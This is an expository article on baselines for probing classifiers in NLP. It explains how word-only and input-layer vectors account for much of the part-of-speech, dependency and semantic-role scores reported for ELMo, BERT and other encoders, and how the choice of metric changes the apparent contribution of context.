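# Lexical and Input-Layer Baselines for Probing Contextual Word Representations

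## Probes, word vectors and what a word reveals without its sentence

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal vectors of a language model. The model's weights stay fixed during this training. If the probe can predict part of speech from the vectors, then the vectors contain information about it. Researchers repeat this for other properties and layers to learn what the model represents and where.

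Many words can be labelled correctly without looking at the sentence. "Hesitantly", for example, is always an adverb. A probe can learn that from any vector that identifies the word, so its success is not evidence that the model has represented anything about the sentence. Researchers measure how much of a score the words alone account for by using lexical baselines, which are probes trained on vectors of the labelled words that carry no information about the surrounding words.

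*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of probing, defines the method formally. An original model f takes a text x and produces intermediate vectors f_l(x) at each layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. The researcher trains g on texts labelled with z and measures its accuracy on held-out labelled texts. The result therefore depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as on the model. Belinkov gives a hypothetical result of 87.8, which nobody can judge as high or low without something to compare it with.

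A probe can be as simple as a linear classifier, which scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector h, plus a constant, and predicts the label with the highest score. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) writes this as softmax(Ah + b). More powerful probes, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), add one or two hidden layers between the vector and the label scores.

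### Vectors with and without context

A word type is a distinct word form, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four types, ignoring capitals. A static embedding assigns each type one fixed vector. The best-known methods for making static embeddings are word2vec, GloVe and fastText. They learn from which words occur near each other in large collections of text, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. According to Belinkov, the first studies that fit the probing framework, from 2015, trained their classifiers on static embeddings. Later studies used these embeddings as a baseline rather than as the object of study.

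A contextual representation is a vector for a token, computed from the whole sentence or, in models that read left to right, from the text up to that point. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". The word has the same static vector in both sentences but different contextual vectors, and the difference may or may not be related to grammar.

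In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) examined three early contextual models: ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT and GPT-2, which are Transformers. In every layer, a single static vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. Static vectors may still predict grammatical labels well, because a word's contextual vector can change a lot while its label stays the same. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which hardly change their meaning or part of speech from one sentence to the next.

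Layer zero, the model's input layer, lies between static word vectors and contextual representations. A Transformer looks up a learned vector for each word or piece of a word before its attention mechanism mixes information between positions. Ethayarajh used this input layer as the uncontextualised baseline for measuring the later layers, and many probing studies do the same.

### Three labelling tasks

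Part-of-speech tagging assigns each token a category such as noun or verb. "Book" is a verb in "book that flight" and a noun in "hand me that book" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*).

Dependency labelling is the task of naming the grammatical relation between a word and its syntactic head (the word it depends on). In "Atmosphere is always fun", "atmosphere" is the nominal subject of "fun". Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the agent and John is the one affected. Both examples come from *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), which casts these tasks and several others in a common format called edge probing. The probe receives the vectors of the relevant words and has to supply only the label, without finding the head or the predicate itself.

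A baseline probe that receives context-free vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" must give the same answer for "Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary", though the roles are reversed. But the probe is still given the two words that stand in a relation, and with a pair like "ate" and "bread" that is nearly enough to identify the role.

### Five baselines on seven sentences

An invented corpus, small enough to count by hand, makes the baselines concrete. The training part has thirteen tokens and the test part ten.

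| Part | Sentence | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training | justice is blind | noun, auxiliary, adjective |
| Training | people love dogs | noun, verb, noun |
| Training | love can hurt people | noun, auxiliary, verb, noun |
| Training | dogs need love | noun, verb, noun |
| Test | people love music | noun, verb, noun |
| Test | love is blind | noun, auxiliary, adjective |
| Test | dogs love kind people | noun, verb, adjective, noun |

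The weakest predictor is the majority-class baseline, which gives every example the most common label in the training data. Seven of the thirteen training tokens are nouns, so it always predicts "noun" and gets 5 of the 10 test tokens right. It doesn't use the word itself, so words absent from the training data pose no extra difficulty.

The most-frequent-label baseline is a lookup table that gives each word the label it had most often in training. "Love" was a noun twice and a verb once, so the baseline always labels it a noun, which is wrong in two of the three test sentences. "Music" and "kind" never occurred in training, so the baseline needs a fallback for them, usually the most common label overall. This fallback is right for "music" but wrong for "kind", so the baseline scores 7 out of 10.

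A word-identity baseline is a trained probe whose input identifies only the word type. The input is usually a one-hot vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's position and zeros elsewhere. A linear probe on such vectors learns a separate set of weights for each type. For tagging, this amounts to rebuilding the lookup table, so the probe would again score 7 here. On tasks with pairs of words, a one-hot probe can combine the evidence of "ate" with that of "bread", which a table indexed by single words cannot do. The probe has no trained weights for an unseen type, so it predicts the label favoured by its bias term, normally the most common one.

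External static embeddings such as GloVe identify the word just as well and add similarity between words. If the vector for "kind" lies among those of other adjectives, a probe can label it correctly even if the word never appeared in the labelled data. One adjective in four training sentences would be weak evidence for this, but a real corpus has thousands. The toy score could then rise to 8. The probe still has no information about the particular sentence. A word can also be missing from the embedding's vocabulary, but this is much rarer because that vocabulary comes from far more text than anyone has labelled by hand. The GloVe vectors that Tenney and colleagues used came from 840 billion tokens of web text.

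Layer zero provides the same sort of vector from inside the model, which allows a cleaner comparison. A gap between BERT and GloVe mixes the effect of context with differences in training text, vector length and how the two systems split up words. Comparing BERT with its own input layer removes most of these differences, since the later layers work from those input vectors. Tenney and colleagues therefore chose the closest context-free baseline they could find for each encoder. For CoVe, a translation-trained encoder built on GloVe vectors, they used GloVe. For ELMo they used the character-based input layer, and for GPT and BERT they used the learned word-piece vectors.

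These input vectors carry information about grammar and meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 input vectors of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, into 200 clusters by similarity. Some clusters held only adjectives, only verbs, or only words ending in "-ing", and 67 had a clear semantic theme, such as clothing or family relations. A probe on layer zero can therefore use a good deal of grammatical information that is already in the input vectors.

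No predictor that has only the word to go on can get all ten test tokens right, because "love" is a verb in two of them and a noun in one, and such a predictor must answer the same way each time. Its best possible result is 2 out of 3 on "love" and 7 out of 7 on the rest, which makes 9 out of 10. In general,

accuracy ≤ Σ_w p(w) · max_t p(t | w),

where p(w) is the share of tokens that belong to type w and p(t | w) is how often that type has label t. To reach the ceiling here a predictor would have to call "love" a verb, against the evidence of the training sentences. One that follows the training data stops at 8.

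Suppose a probe on contextual vectors labels all ten tokens correctly. It beats the most-frequent-label rule by three tokens, but only one of the three strictly requires the sentence. Another comes from better handling of an unseen word, and the third from a change in how often "love" is a verb. The gap over the most-frequent-label rule therefore overstates the contribution of context, and a stronger lexical baseline narrows that gap.

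Pimentel and colleagues express the same limit in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If T is the label, W the word type and e(W) any vector looked up from the type, then I(T; W) ≥ I(T; e(W)). A one-hot, random or fastText vector therefore cannot contain more information about the label than the word's identity does. Probes score differently on these vectors because they learn from limited data, and some vectors make the learning easier or help the probe generalize to rare and unseen words.

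### How ambiguous English words are

How well a word alone predicts its part of speech depends on how many words, like "love", can be more than one part of speech. Jurafsky and Martin report counts for two standard English corpora, the Wall Street Journal (WSJ) and Brown, using 45 part-of-speech tags.

| | WSJ | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Types with more than one tag | 7,025 (14%) | 8,050 (15%) |
| Tokens of those types | 711,780 (55%) | 786,646 (67%) |

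Ambiguous words make up a minority of the vocabulary but most of running text, because they include many of the most common words. "Back", for example, takes six tags, including adjective ("a back seat"), noun ("in the back") and verb ("senators back the bill").

Although about half the tokens are ambiguous, Jurafsky and Martin put the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent tag at about 92% on the WSJ test sections. Good taggers and human annotators reach about 97%. The baseline does well because a word's possible tags are seldom equally likely. For example, "a" can be the name of a letter, but it is nearly always a determiner. If the baseline got every unambiguous token right, it would need to get about 85% of the ambiguous ones right to reach 92% overall. Some of its errors also come from unknown words, and better guesses about those can raise its accuracy on English from about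 90% to nearly 94%.

A part-of-speech probe with 97% accuracy beats a baseline of about 92% by about five points, and any evidence that it uses context has to come from that gap. The gap looks larger as a relative error reduction, which is the share of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids. Going from 8 errors per hundred tokens to 3 cuts errors by more than 60%. Both figures are correct, but they give different impressions, so it helps to check which one a study reports.

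Baseline scores also depend on the amount of labelled data. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained a set of probes on a tenth of their usual data. The most-frequent-label rule then scored 88.6% on part-of-speech tagging. A probe on the input layer of an encoder with random weights, where a vector can do little more than identify its word, scored 88.3%. The trained input layer of one bidirectional language model reached 89.7%, and that model's second layer reached 95.5%. Training therefore improved the input layer's score by 1.4 points, and most of the gain appeared above that layer.

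Zhang and Bowman also tested supertagging, which uses much finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The lookup rule scored only 68.3% on this task, compared with 70.1% for the same model's input layer and 89.4% for its second layer. Words alone are much less predictive of these labels, so a probe has far more room to benefit from context.

### Position and spelling at layer zero

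Layer zero can contain information beyond the word itself, so it is not always the word-only baseline that the ceiling requires. BERT's input vector for each token is the sum of three vectors, which represent the word piece, the segment of text it belongs to and its position in the sequence. In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) trained classifiers to pick out the nth token of a sentence, for n from 2 to 9, from single vectors. The classifiers were about as accurate on BERT's full input vectors as on any of its layers, but without the position vector, accuracy fell below that of every layer.

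Position can help with grammatical labels, because only a few parts of speech commonly open an English sentence. In the invented corpus, "love" is a noun in first position and a verb in second, in both the training and the test sentences. A probe given the word and its position could therefore get 10 out of 10, above the word-only ceiling of 9, without any information about neighbouring words. The effect in real text must be far weaker. Still, the two baselines are not interchangeable, because BERT's full layer zero, which includes position, is slightly stronger than the word-piece vectors alone.

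Not every model has this problem. ELMo's input layer uses no position information, as Ethayarajh notes, and "love" has the same vector there in every sentence. The input layer of Llama 3.1, a more recent open model, also depends only on the word, according to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), a brain-recording study that used that layer as a non-contextual comparison.

An input layer may also carry information about spelling. ELMo builds its input vectors from the letters of the word, and most Transformers split rarer words into pieces, so a probe on layer zero often has access to prefixes and suffixes. These can be strong clues to a word's part of speech. An unfamiliar English word ending in "-ously", for example, is almost certainly an adverb. Early taggers used this pattern by giving an unknown word the tag most common among words with the same last three letters.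 Tenney and colleagues found that the input vectors of ELMo and GPT beat GloVe on every task but one, by 5.4 and 2.4 points on average, and suggested better handling of word structure as a possible reason. Spelling is available without the sentence, so if the contextual model can use it and the baseline cannot, some of the improvement attributed to context may come from spelling.

Splitting words into pieces can also weaken the baseline. Llama 3.1 splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew", and the EEG study represented each word by its last piece, so the layer-zero vector for "corkscrew" is just the vector for "crew". In higher layers, the last piece's vector also contains information from the earlier pieces, so part of any improvement over layer zero comes from putting the word back together. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) also used the last piece in its tests of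 25 models, whereas Pimentel and colleagues averaged the output vectors of all the pieces. The choice could matter much more for languages with long, heavily inflected words than for English.

Researchers often use two further controls alongside the lexical baselines. A randomly initialised encoder has the architecture of the trained model but random weights in some or all of its layers, so a probe on its vectors measures the accuracy achievable from word identity and untrained mixing of neighbouring words. In the Transformers that *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested this way, accuracy came almost entirely from word identity, and disturbing the input changed it by less than one percentage point. A control task gives each word type a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising the label for each type.

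Hewitt and Liang found that an MLP probe on ELMo's first contextual layer predicted labels assigned at random to each word type with 92.8% accuracy, against 97.3% for real parts of speech. Word identity was evidently still easy to recover one layer above the input. Li and Subramani found something similar in newer models, where linear probes recovered a word's base form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers and less reliably in deeper ones. A probe on contextual vectors can therefore use the same word-by-word associations as any lexical baseline, even when the model has also computed something about the sentence.

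## Edge probing: a lexical baseline for every encoder and task

Tenney and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on contextual vectors from several encoders and on the context-free vectors closest to each encoder. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of what context adds on each task. This estimate depends heavily on how one measures the difference and on what input the baseline receives.

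### The probe and its score

Edge probing treats every task as labelling one or two spans, where a span is a run of consecutive tokens. The name comes from graphs, where an edge is a labelled link between two items. Part-of-speech tagging uses one single-token span. Dependency labelling uses two single-token spans, the word and its head. For semantic role labelling, one span is the predicate and the other is the whole argument, which can be several words long. For example, given "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", the probe should predict A1, the label for the thing acted on.

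The same format covers tasks that depend more on meaning. In entity labelling, the probe predicts what type of thing a name refers to, such as an organisation for "Disney". In coreference, it predicts whether two mentions refer to the same thing. In relation classification, it predicts which real-world relation holds between two nouns, such as cause and effect.

The probe first reduces each token's vector e_i to 256 numbers, using separate weights for the two spans (k = 1 or 2):

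e_i^(k) = A^(k) e_i + b^(k).

It then pools the vectors within each span into one. A learned scoring rule gives each token a number, a softmax turns these numbers into weights a_i that add up to 1, and the span's vector is the weighted sum

r^(k) = Σ_i a_i e_i^(k).

Finally, a two-layer MLP takes the span vectors and gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1.

The pooling uses only the vectors inside the spans, so information about the rest of the sentence can enter only through the contextual vectors. With lexical vectors, the pooling also discards word order within a span, so "ice cream" and "cream ice" produce the same span vector.

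Because the probe scores each label independently, it can give an item several labels or none at all. Tenney and colleagues therefore used F1, which penalises both wrong labels and missing ones:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the correct labels the probe gave, FP the wrong labels it gave, and FN the correct labels it failed to give. Suppose a probe has 100 dependencies to label. It labels 90 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and gives the other 5 no label. Then TP is 90, FP is 5 and FN is 10, so F1 is 180/195, or 92.3%, although only 90% of the items have the right label. If the probe always gave exactly one label, F1 would equal accuracy. The study adds up the counts over all labels before computing F1 (micro-averaging), so common labels have the most influence on the result.

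### Baseline and full scores

Each baseline used the encoder's matching context-free vectors: GloVe for CoVe, and the model's own word vectors for the others. Every full representation also included these lexical vectors. For CoVe, the full vector was the GloVe vector joined end to end with the output of the top layer. For ELMo, it was a weighted sum of the input layer and the two layers above it:

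e_i = γ(s_0 h_{0,i} + s_1 h_{1,i} + s_2 h_{2,i}).

Here h_{0,i} is the input vector of token i, and the probe learns the weights γ and s separately for each task. Tenney and colleagues tried both methods on GPT and BERT. The weighted sum scored one to three points higher on average, and the table below uses it.

The encoders date from 2017 and 2018, and later sections cover newer models. In each cell, the first number is the lexical baseline's F1 score and the second is the full representation's.

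| Task | CoVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 85.7 → 94.0 | 90.4 → 96.7 | 88.2 → 95.0 | 88.4 → 96.7 | 88.1 → 96.9 |
| Dependencies | 75.0 → 83.6 | 80.4 → 93.9 | 77.7 → 94.1 | 80.1 → 95.1 | 80.2 → 95.4 |
| Semantic roles, all | 59.7 → 80.4 | 74.1 → 90.1 | 67.7 → 89.7 | 75.4 → 91.3 | 76.5 → 92.3 |
| Core roles | 56.2 → 81.0 | 73.6 → 92.6 | 65.1 → 92.0 | 74.9 → 93.6 | 76.3 → 94.6 |
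| Non-core roles | 67.7 → 78.8 | 75.4 → 84.1 | 73.9 → 84.1 | 76.4 → 85.9 | 76.9 → 86.9 |
| Entities | 88.4 → 90.3 | 92.0 → 95.6 | 88.6 → 92.5 | 90.9 → 96.2 | 91.8 → 96.5 |
| Coreference | 72.9 → 79.2 | 75.3 → 84.0 | 71.8 → 86.3 | 74.9 → 90.2 | 75.7 → 91.4 |
| Relation classification | 51.0 → 60.6 | 55.7 → 77.8 | 58.2 → 81.0 | 57.4 → 82.0 | 56.2 → 82.4 |

The full representation scores higher than the lexical baseline for every encoder and task. Tenney and colleagues put the 95% margin of error for these tasks at half a point or less. That looks too small for relation classification, which has only about 2,700 test items. A simple binomial estimate would be nearer 1.6 points, though the gaps on that task are far larger than either figure.

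The baselines are nevertheless high. Given only a word and its head, without the rest of the sentence, the probe on ELMo's input layer scored 80.4 on dependencies, a task with 49 labels. The same baseline scored 92.0 on entities, presumably because the type of many entities is clear from their names.

Core roles are the main participants in an event, such as the one who pushes and the one who is pushed. Non-core roles cover additional information such as purpose, cause or negation. ELMo's baseline scores on the two groups are within two points of each other, but the full representation adds 19.0 points on core roles and fewer than 9 on non-core roles. The other encoders show a similar imbalance. Tenney and colleagues link this imbalance to syntax, because core roles closely follow grammatical relations such as subject and object.

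### Three readings of the same gap

The simplest measure of a gap is the difference in points. For ELMo on part of speech, this is 96.7 − 90.4 = 6.3. Relative error reduction divides this difference by the baseline's distance from a perfect score, 100 − 90.4 = 9.6, which gives 66%. One can also divide the baseline by the full score, 90.4/96.7, and conclude that the words alone account for 93% of it. The table gives all three measures for ELMo, calculated using the rounded scores above.

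| Task | Gap in points | Relative error reduction | Baseline's share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 6.3 | 66% | 93% |
| Dependencies | 13.5 | 69% | 86% |
| Semantic roles, all | 16.0 | 62% | 82% |
| Core roles | 19.0 | 72% | 79% |
| Non-core roles | 8.7 | 35% | 90% |
| Entities | 3.6 | 45% | 96% |
| Coreference | 8.7 | 35% | 90% |
| Relation classification | 22.1 | 50% | 72% |

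Measured by the gap in points between the baseline and the full score, relation classification looks like the most contextual task and part of speech like one of the least. When the tasks are ranked by relative error reduction, core roles come first, with dependencies and part of speech close behind, and relation classification drops to the middle. Entities and coreference also swap places, because context adds more points on coreference but removes a larger share of the errors on entities. Ranking the tasks by the baseline's share of the full score gives almost the same order as ranking them by the gap in points, because the full scores are fairly similar.

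This matters for the study's main conclusion that contextual vectors improve on lexical ones mostly in syntax and less in meaning. Relative error reduction fits that conclusion well, since it is largest on the most syntactic tasks in the table. The gap in points fits it less well, because it is largest on a task designed to require semantic reasoning and among the smallest on part-of-speech tagging. To address the small gaps on part of speech and entities, Tenney and colleagues quoted relative reductions of 66% and 44%, but they discussed most of the other tasks in points.

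Relative error reduction is the better guide to how much of the lexical baseline's error context removes, because a task with a baseline of 90.4 cannot gain 22 points, however much its labels depend on the sentence. But the measure assumes that a perfect score is possible. If ELMo's limit on part-of-speech tagging were the roughly 97% that human annotators reach on news text, it would have closed 6.3 of the 6.6 available points, or 95%. Also, 100 minus F1 is not strictly a count of errors, because its denominator includes the number of correct labels.

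The baseline's share of the full score can be badly misleading because both scores include points a probe could get by guessing. Tenney and colleagues included a set of difficult pronoun problems, known as Winograd schemas, with equal numbers of true and false pairs, so guessing would score about 50. ELMo's baseline scored 54.3 and the full representation 53.5, with a margin of error of about three points. The baseline's share is therefore 101%, even though neither probe had learned much.

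Under any measure, the result depends on the encoder as well as the task. On coreference, context removes 35% of the errors for ELMo, the lowest figure in the table. For BERT-large, it raises the score from 75.7 to 91.4 and removes 65% of the errors, a larger share than on entities or relation classification. The two encoders' lexical baselines differ by less than half a point, so the change comes almost entirely from the stronger encoder.

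ELMo's gain over its lexical baseline also depends on the labels. In semantic proto-role labelling, the probe receives the same kind of predicate and argument as for core roles but has to predict properties such as whether a participant is aware of the action. On one of two datasets for this task, ELMo improved on its baseline only from 82.1 to 83.1, about the size of the margin of error, compared with a gain of 19 points on core roles.

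### Neighbouring words and key words

When an encoder outperforms the lexical baseline, the gap shows that information from outside the spans helps. That information might come from the structure of the whole sentence or only from neighbouring words. To separate these possibilities, Tenney and colleagues added neighbouring words to the lexical baseline by replacing the probe's first step with a convolution, a learned function that combines each token's vector with those of the tokens beside it.

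Averaged over tasks, the extended baseline closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo with one neighbour on each side, and 79% with two. On constituent labelling, which involves classifying phrases as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on, the lexical baseline scored 69.1 and ELMo 84.6. Two neighbours on each side were enough to recover all of that gain from context.

According to the study, the wider window accounts for 80% to 90% of "ELMo performance" on part of speech, dependencies and core roles. This must mean 80% to 90% of the gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo, since the baseline already reaches 93% of ELMo's score on part of speech. On dependencies, the window would then account for about 11 or 12 points of the 13.5-point gap, leaving between one and three points for words outside the window. The window fell further short of ELMo on coreference, non-core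 roles and proto-roles, where ELMo's smaller gains depended more on distant words.

The convolution shows where helpful information can be found, but ELMo may get it from elsewhere. The window probe also has the advantage of learning to combine neighbouring words from labelled examples of the task (about 200,000 for dependencies), whereas ELMo learned to combine words by predicting text, without those labels. Even so, the result limits what we can conclude from the gap, because a probe that uses only a few adjacent words could achieve most of the improvement over the lexical baseline. Random mixing of the context is not enough, however, because ELMo's learned weights account for over 70% of its improvement, measured against a version with random weights above the input layer.

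In relation classification, the two spans are nouns that may be far apart, and the word that reveals the relation can be anywhere in the sentence. "Caused", for example, strongly suggests a cause-and-effect relation. Tenney and colleagues therefore gave the lexical baseline a bag-of-words feature for this task, which records the words that occur in the sentence but not their order. This closed more than 70% of the 22.1-point gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo, so the extended baseline must have gained at least 15 points and reached about 71, against 77.8 for ELMo.

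The task with the largest gap in points is therefore also one where a list of the words in the sentence accounts for most of the improvement. The list provides context from outside the spans, but it requires no analysis of how the words fit together. The same feature captured 20% to 50% of the improvement on entities, depending on the encoder, and much less on the other tasks.

The clearest evidence of longer-range structure comes from splitting the dependency scores by distance. For full ELMo, F1 fell by only 7 points from adjacent words to words with eight others between them. Scores for the window baselines and for ELMo with random weights fell rapidly as the distance grew.

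The mix of labels also changes with distance along this curve. Close pairs include many easy cases, such as an article and its noun, while distant pairs include more links between clauses, so a decline could partly reflect harder labels. But all the probes are tested on the same labels at any given distance, and ELMo's growing lead over the window baselines is harder to explain without information from beyond the window. That lead applies to a minority of cases, since the window baselines close much of the overall gap.

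### What the baseline receives

The spans come from human annotators, who needed the whole sentence to find each word's head or the exact boundaries of an argument. So although the baseline has no contextual vectors, it benefits from a partial analysis of the sentence, which helps explain its score of 80 on dependencies. Tenney and colleagues supplied the spans to isolate the labelling step, and they warn that the scores are not comparable with those of systems that must also find the spans.

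Gold spans also affect comparisons between tasks, because they give the baseline different amounts of text. It receives one word for part of speech and two for dependencies, but for semantic roles it receives the predicate and every word of an argument such as "the important thing about Disney". The role baseline is therefore lexical only in a fairly loose sense, since the words inside an argument often provide context for one another. If an argument opens with "because", its role is clear without any help from the encoder. The gaps on roles and part of speech are thus not quite comparable. The gap on roles measures information from outside the argument and predicate, plus the word order inside them, whereas the gap on part of speech measures everything beyond a single word.

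The baseline also lacks the relative order of the two words. The probe receives the dependent and the head in fixed slots, regardless of which comes first in the sentence. In English this order is a strong clue, since a noun before its verb is usually the subject and a noun after it is often the object. The word-piece vectors in the GPT and BERT baselines do not supply it, but the layers above them receive position information from the start. Some of the gain on dependencies and core roles may therefore come from the order of the two words alone. A baseline with the two words and their order would measure this directly. The window baselines do so only in part, because neighbouring words can reveal the order only when the two words are close together.

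Including layer zero in the full representation is easier to defend. A probe on the full representation can always use the lexical vectors alone, either by ignoring the rest of a concatenated vector or by putting all the weight in a weighted sum on layer zero. Apart from differences in training, the full score should therefore never fall below the baseline, and the gap between them measures what the upper layers add to the lexical vectors. However, the full score does not measure how much information the upper layers contain by themselves.

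In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) reran the edge probing tasks on ELMo one layer at a time. On dependencies, the first contextual layer alone reached 94.0% accuracy, almost identical to the mixture of layers' F1 of 93.9, so adding layer zero was evidently unnecessary for that task.

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, found a different pattern for coreference. They used linear probes to predict whether two mentions refer to the same entity. ELMo's input layer scored 72.9%, while its two contextual layers scored 71.3% and 68.5%. A weighted mixture of all three reached 73.2%, so the mixture's score alone would not show that the linear probe did worse on the contextual layers than on the input layer. These scores are not directly comparable with those from edge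 probing, because both the probe and the method of making false pairs were different.

### Which word vectors make the baseline

GloVe and ELMo's character layer are both lexical, but their edge probing scores differ considerably. On part of speech, GloVe scores 85.7 and ELMo's character layer scores 90.4, a difference of 4.7 points. On semantic roles, they differ by 14.4 points. These gaps are large compared with many of the improvements researchers attribute to context.

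Tenney and colleagues matched the baseline to each encoder, which kept differences in word vectors out of the measured gains. If they had used GloVe as the baseline for every encoder, ELMo's gain on part of speech would have been 11.0 points instead of 6.3, with 43% of it due to better word vectors. Its gain on semantic roles would have been 30.4 points instead of 16.0, with almost half due to the word vectors.

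Matching each baseline to its encoder creates a different problem when comparing encoders. An encoder with a weaker baseline has more to gain, so a large gap over its own input layer does not mean that it represents sentences better. CoVe starts from a weaker baseline than ELMo and gains about as much on average across the suite (9.0 against 9.1 points), but ELMo's full scores are 6.3 points higher on average. On semantic roles, CoVe gains more than ELMo (20.7 against 16.0 points) but finishes 9.7 points lower.

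Liu and colleagues used GloVe as a common baseline and also reported results for each model's input layer, so the two baselines can be compared directly. The table gives the accuracy of their linear probes. The first three tasks use web text from the English Web Treebank. "Finding the head" means deciding whether one word is the head of another, which is false for half of the examples.

| Vectors | Part of speech | Dependency label | Finding the head | Coreference |
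|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 83.9 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 73.0 |
| ELMo, input layer | 89.7 | 78.5 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
| GPT, input layer | 87.4 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 72.6 |
| BERT-base, input layer | 86.8 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 74.9 |
| ELMo, best contextual layer | 95.6 | 93.0 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| BERT-base, best contextual layer | 95.2 | 93.4 | 86.5 | 76.9 |

On part of speech, ELMo beats GloVe by 11.7 points and its own input layer by 5.9, so using the input layer as the baseline halves the apparent contribution of context. BERT-base beats GloVe by 11.3 points and its own input layer by 8.4.

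No set of lexical vectors is strongest on every task. ELMo's input layer leads on part of speech, GPT's on dependency labels, and BERT's on finding the head. On part-of-speech tagging of news text, BERT's input layer scores 90.0%, slightly below GloVe at 90.5% and further below ELMo's character-based layer at 93.3%. Liu and colleagues represented each word by its last subword piece, which may explain BERT's lower score.

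BERT's lead in finding the head probably has less to do with words. The input layers of BERT and GPT normally include position. A word's true head tends to be nearby, while the false heads in this test were random words from the same sentence, so position would help a probe tell them apart. The pattern is even clearer on news text, where BERT's input layer scores 83.0%, ELMo's 78.3% and GloVe 74.1%.

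It is therefore hard to name a single correct baseline. A model's own word vectors are the best choice for measuring what its later layers add. The strongest available lexical vectors are better for measuring how much a label depends on sentence context.

### Changing the metric or the pooling

Voita and Titov reran the tasks with a probe that had to choose exactly one label, and measured its accuracy. They also measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who has only the vectors. This length also reflects how hard the probe is to learn, so it is short when the vectors make the labels both predictable and easy to learn. The table compares ELMo's input layer with its first contextual layer, next to the original F1 scores.

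| Task | F1, baseline → mixed layers | Accuracy, input → first layer | Description length in kilobits, input → first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 → 96.7 | 91.3 → 97.8 | 462 → 192 |
| Dependencies | 80.4 → 93.9 | 80.9 → 94.0 | 175 → 74 |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 → 90.1 | 81.1 → 91.9 | 381 → 212 |
| Entities | 92.0 → 95.6 | 92.3 → 95.0 | 40 → 27 |
| Coreference | 75.3 → 84.0 | 89.9 → 92.9 | 60 → 51 |
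| Relation classification | 55.7 → 77.8 | 55.8 → 75.2 | 15.9 → 8.8 |

The results for part of speech and dependencies hardly change between F1 and accuracy. On semantic roles, the baseline rises by 7 points and the gap shrinks from 16.0 to 10.8. When a probe scores every label separately, all the scores may be too low for it to predict any label, which F1 counts as a miss. These misses should lower the baseline's score more than the contextual probe's, because the baseline's predictions are less certain. This cannot fully explain the change, because the relation classification baseline, the weakest of all, does not rise. On coreference, the gap falls from 8.7 points to 3.0, probably in part because accuracy also counts pairs of mentions correctly labeled as not coreferent. The two studies also used somewhat different sets of pairs.

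Description length gives another ordering of the tasks. Going up one layer shortens the code by 58% for both part of speech and dependencies, by about 45% for semantic roles and relation classification, and by only 15% for coreference. This ordering is close to the one by relative error reduction and far from the one by points. The result supports the view that part of speech depends on context, even though the words alone are enough for a high score.

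The pooling method can also change the baseline. Tenney and colleagues used the same learned weighting throughout, but *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (2020) compared several ways of combining the tokens in a span and found that the best one varied greatly by task. Taking the largest value across tokens at each vector position was reliable overall.

*Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the edge probing tasks but changes the pooling and the metric. It tests BERT, T5 and a version of Llama-3-8B adapted to read in both directions, represents each span by its first token, and uses macro F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Under these conditions, BERT-base scored 26.2 on semantic roles, compared with 91.3 in the original study, and Llama-3-8B scored 22.2. Scores from the two versions of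 the suite are not directly comparable.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether extra processing between the model and the probe would help. Adding an MLP raised BERT's score on dependencies from 57.5 to 66.6 and Llama's from 58.8 to 64.3. Their main comparison has no lexical baseline, so it does not show how much of either score, or of the improvement, comes from the words themselves. The original baseline scores are not a substitute. If the probe receives only the first token of "the important thing about Disney", a lexical baseline can use only the predicate and the word "the", while a contextual vector for "the" can carry information about the whole phrase.

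## Recovering dependency trees from vectors that ignore context

In the dependency task of edge probing, annotators have already marked each word's head, and the probe only has to label the relation. Word vectors are much worse at finding the head. In "old dogs chase cats", a probe given that "old" depends on "dogs" can label the relation from those two words, since an adjective that depends on a noun is nearly always its modifier. But finding which noun "old" depends on requires word order, because "dogs chase old cats" contains the same four static vectors. A probe that ignores word order must attach "old" to the same noun in both sentences.

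Repeated words make the tree even harder to recover. In "yesterday the dog chased the cat", one "the" belongs to "dog" and the other to "cat". Both have the same static vector, so the probe must score them equally as partners for "dog".

In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) tested both tasks with the same kind of MLP probe. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text with hand-annotated grammar.

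| Vectors | Naming the relation | Finding the head |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, input layer | 86% | 37% |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 93% | 84% |
| BERT-base, input layer | 83% | 60% |
| BERT-base, layer 8 | 90% | 81% |

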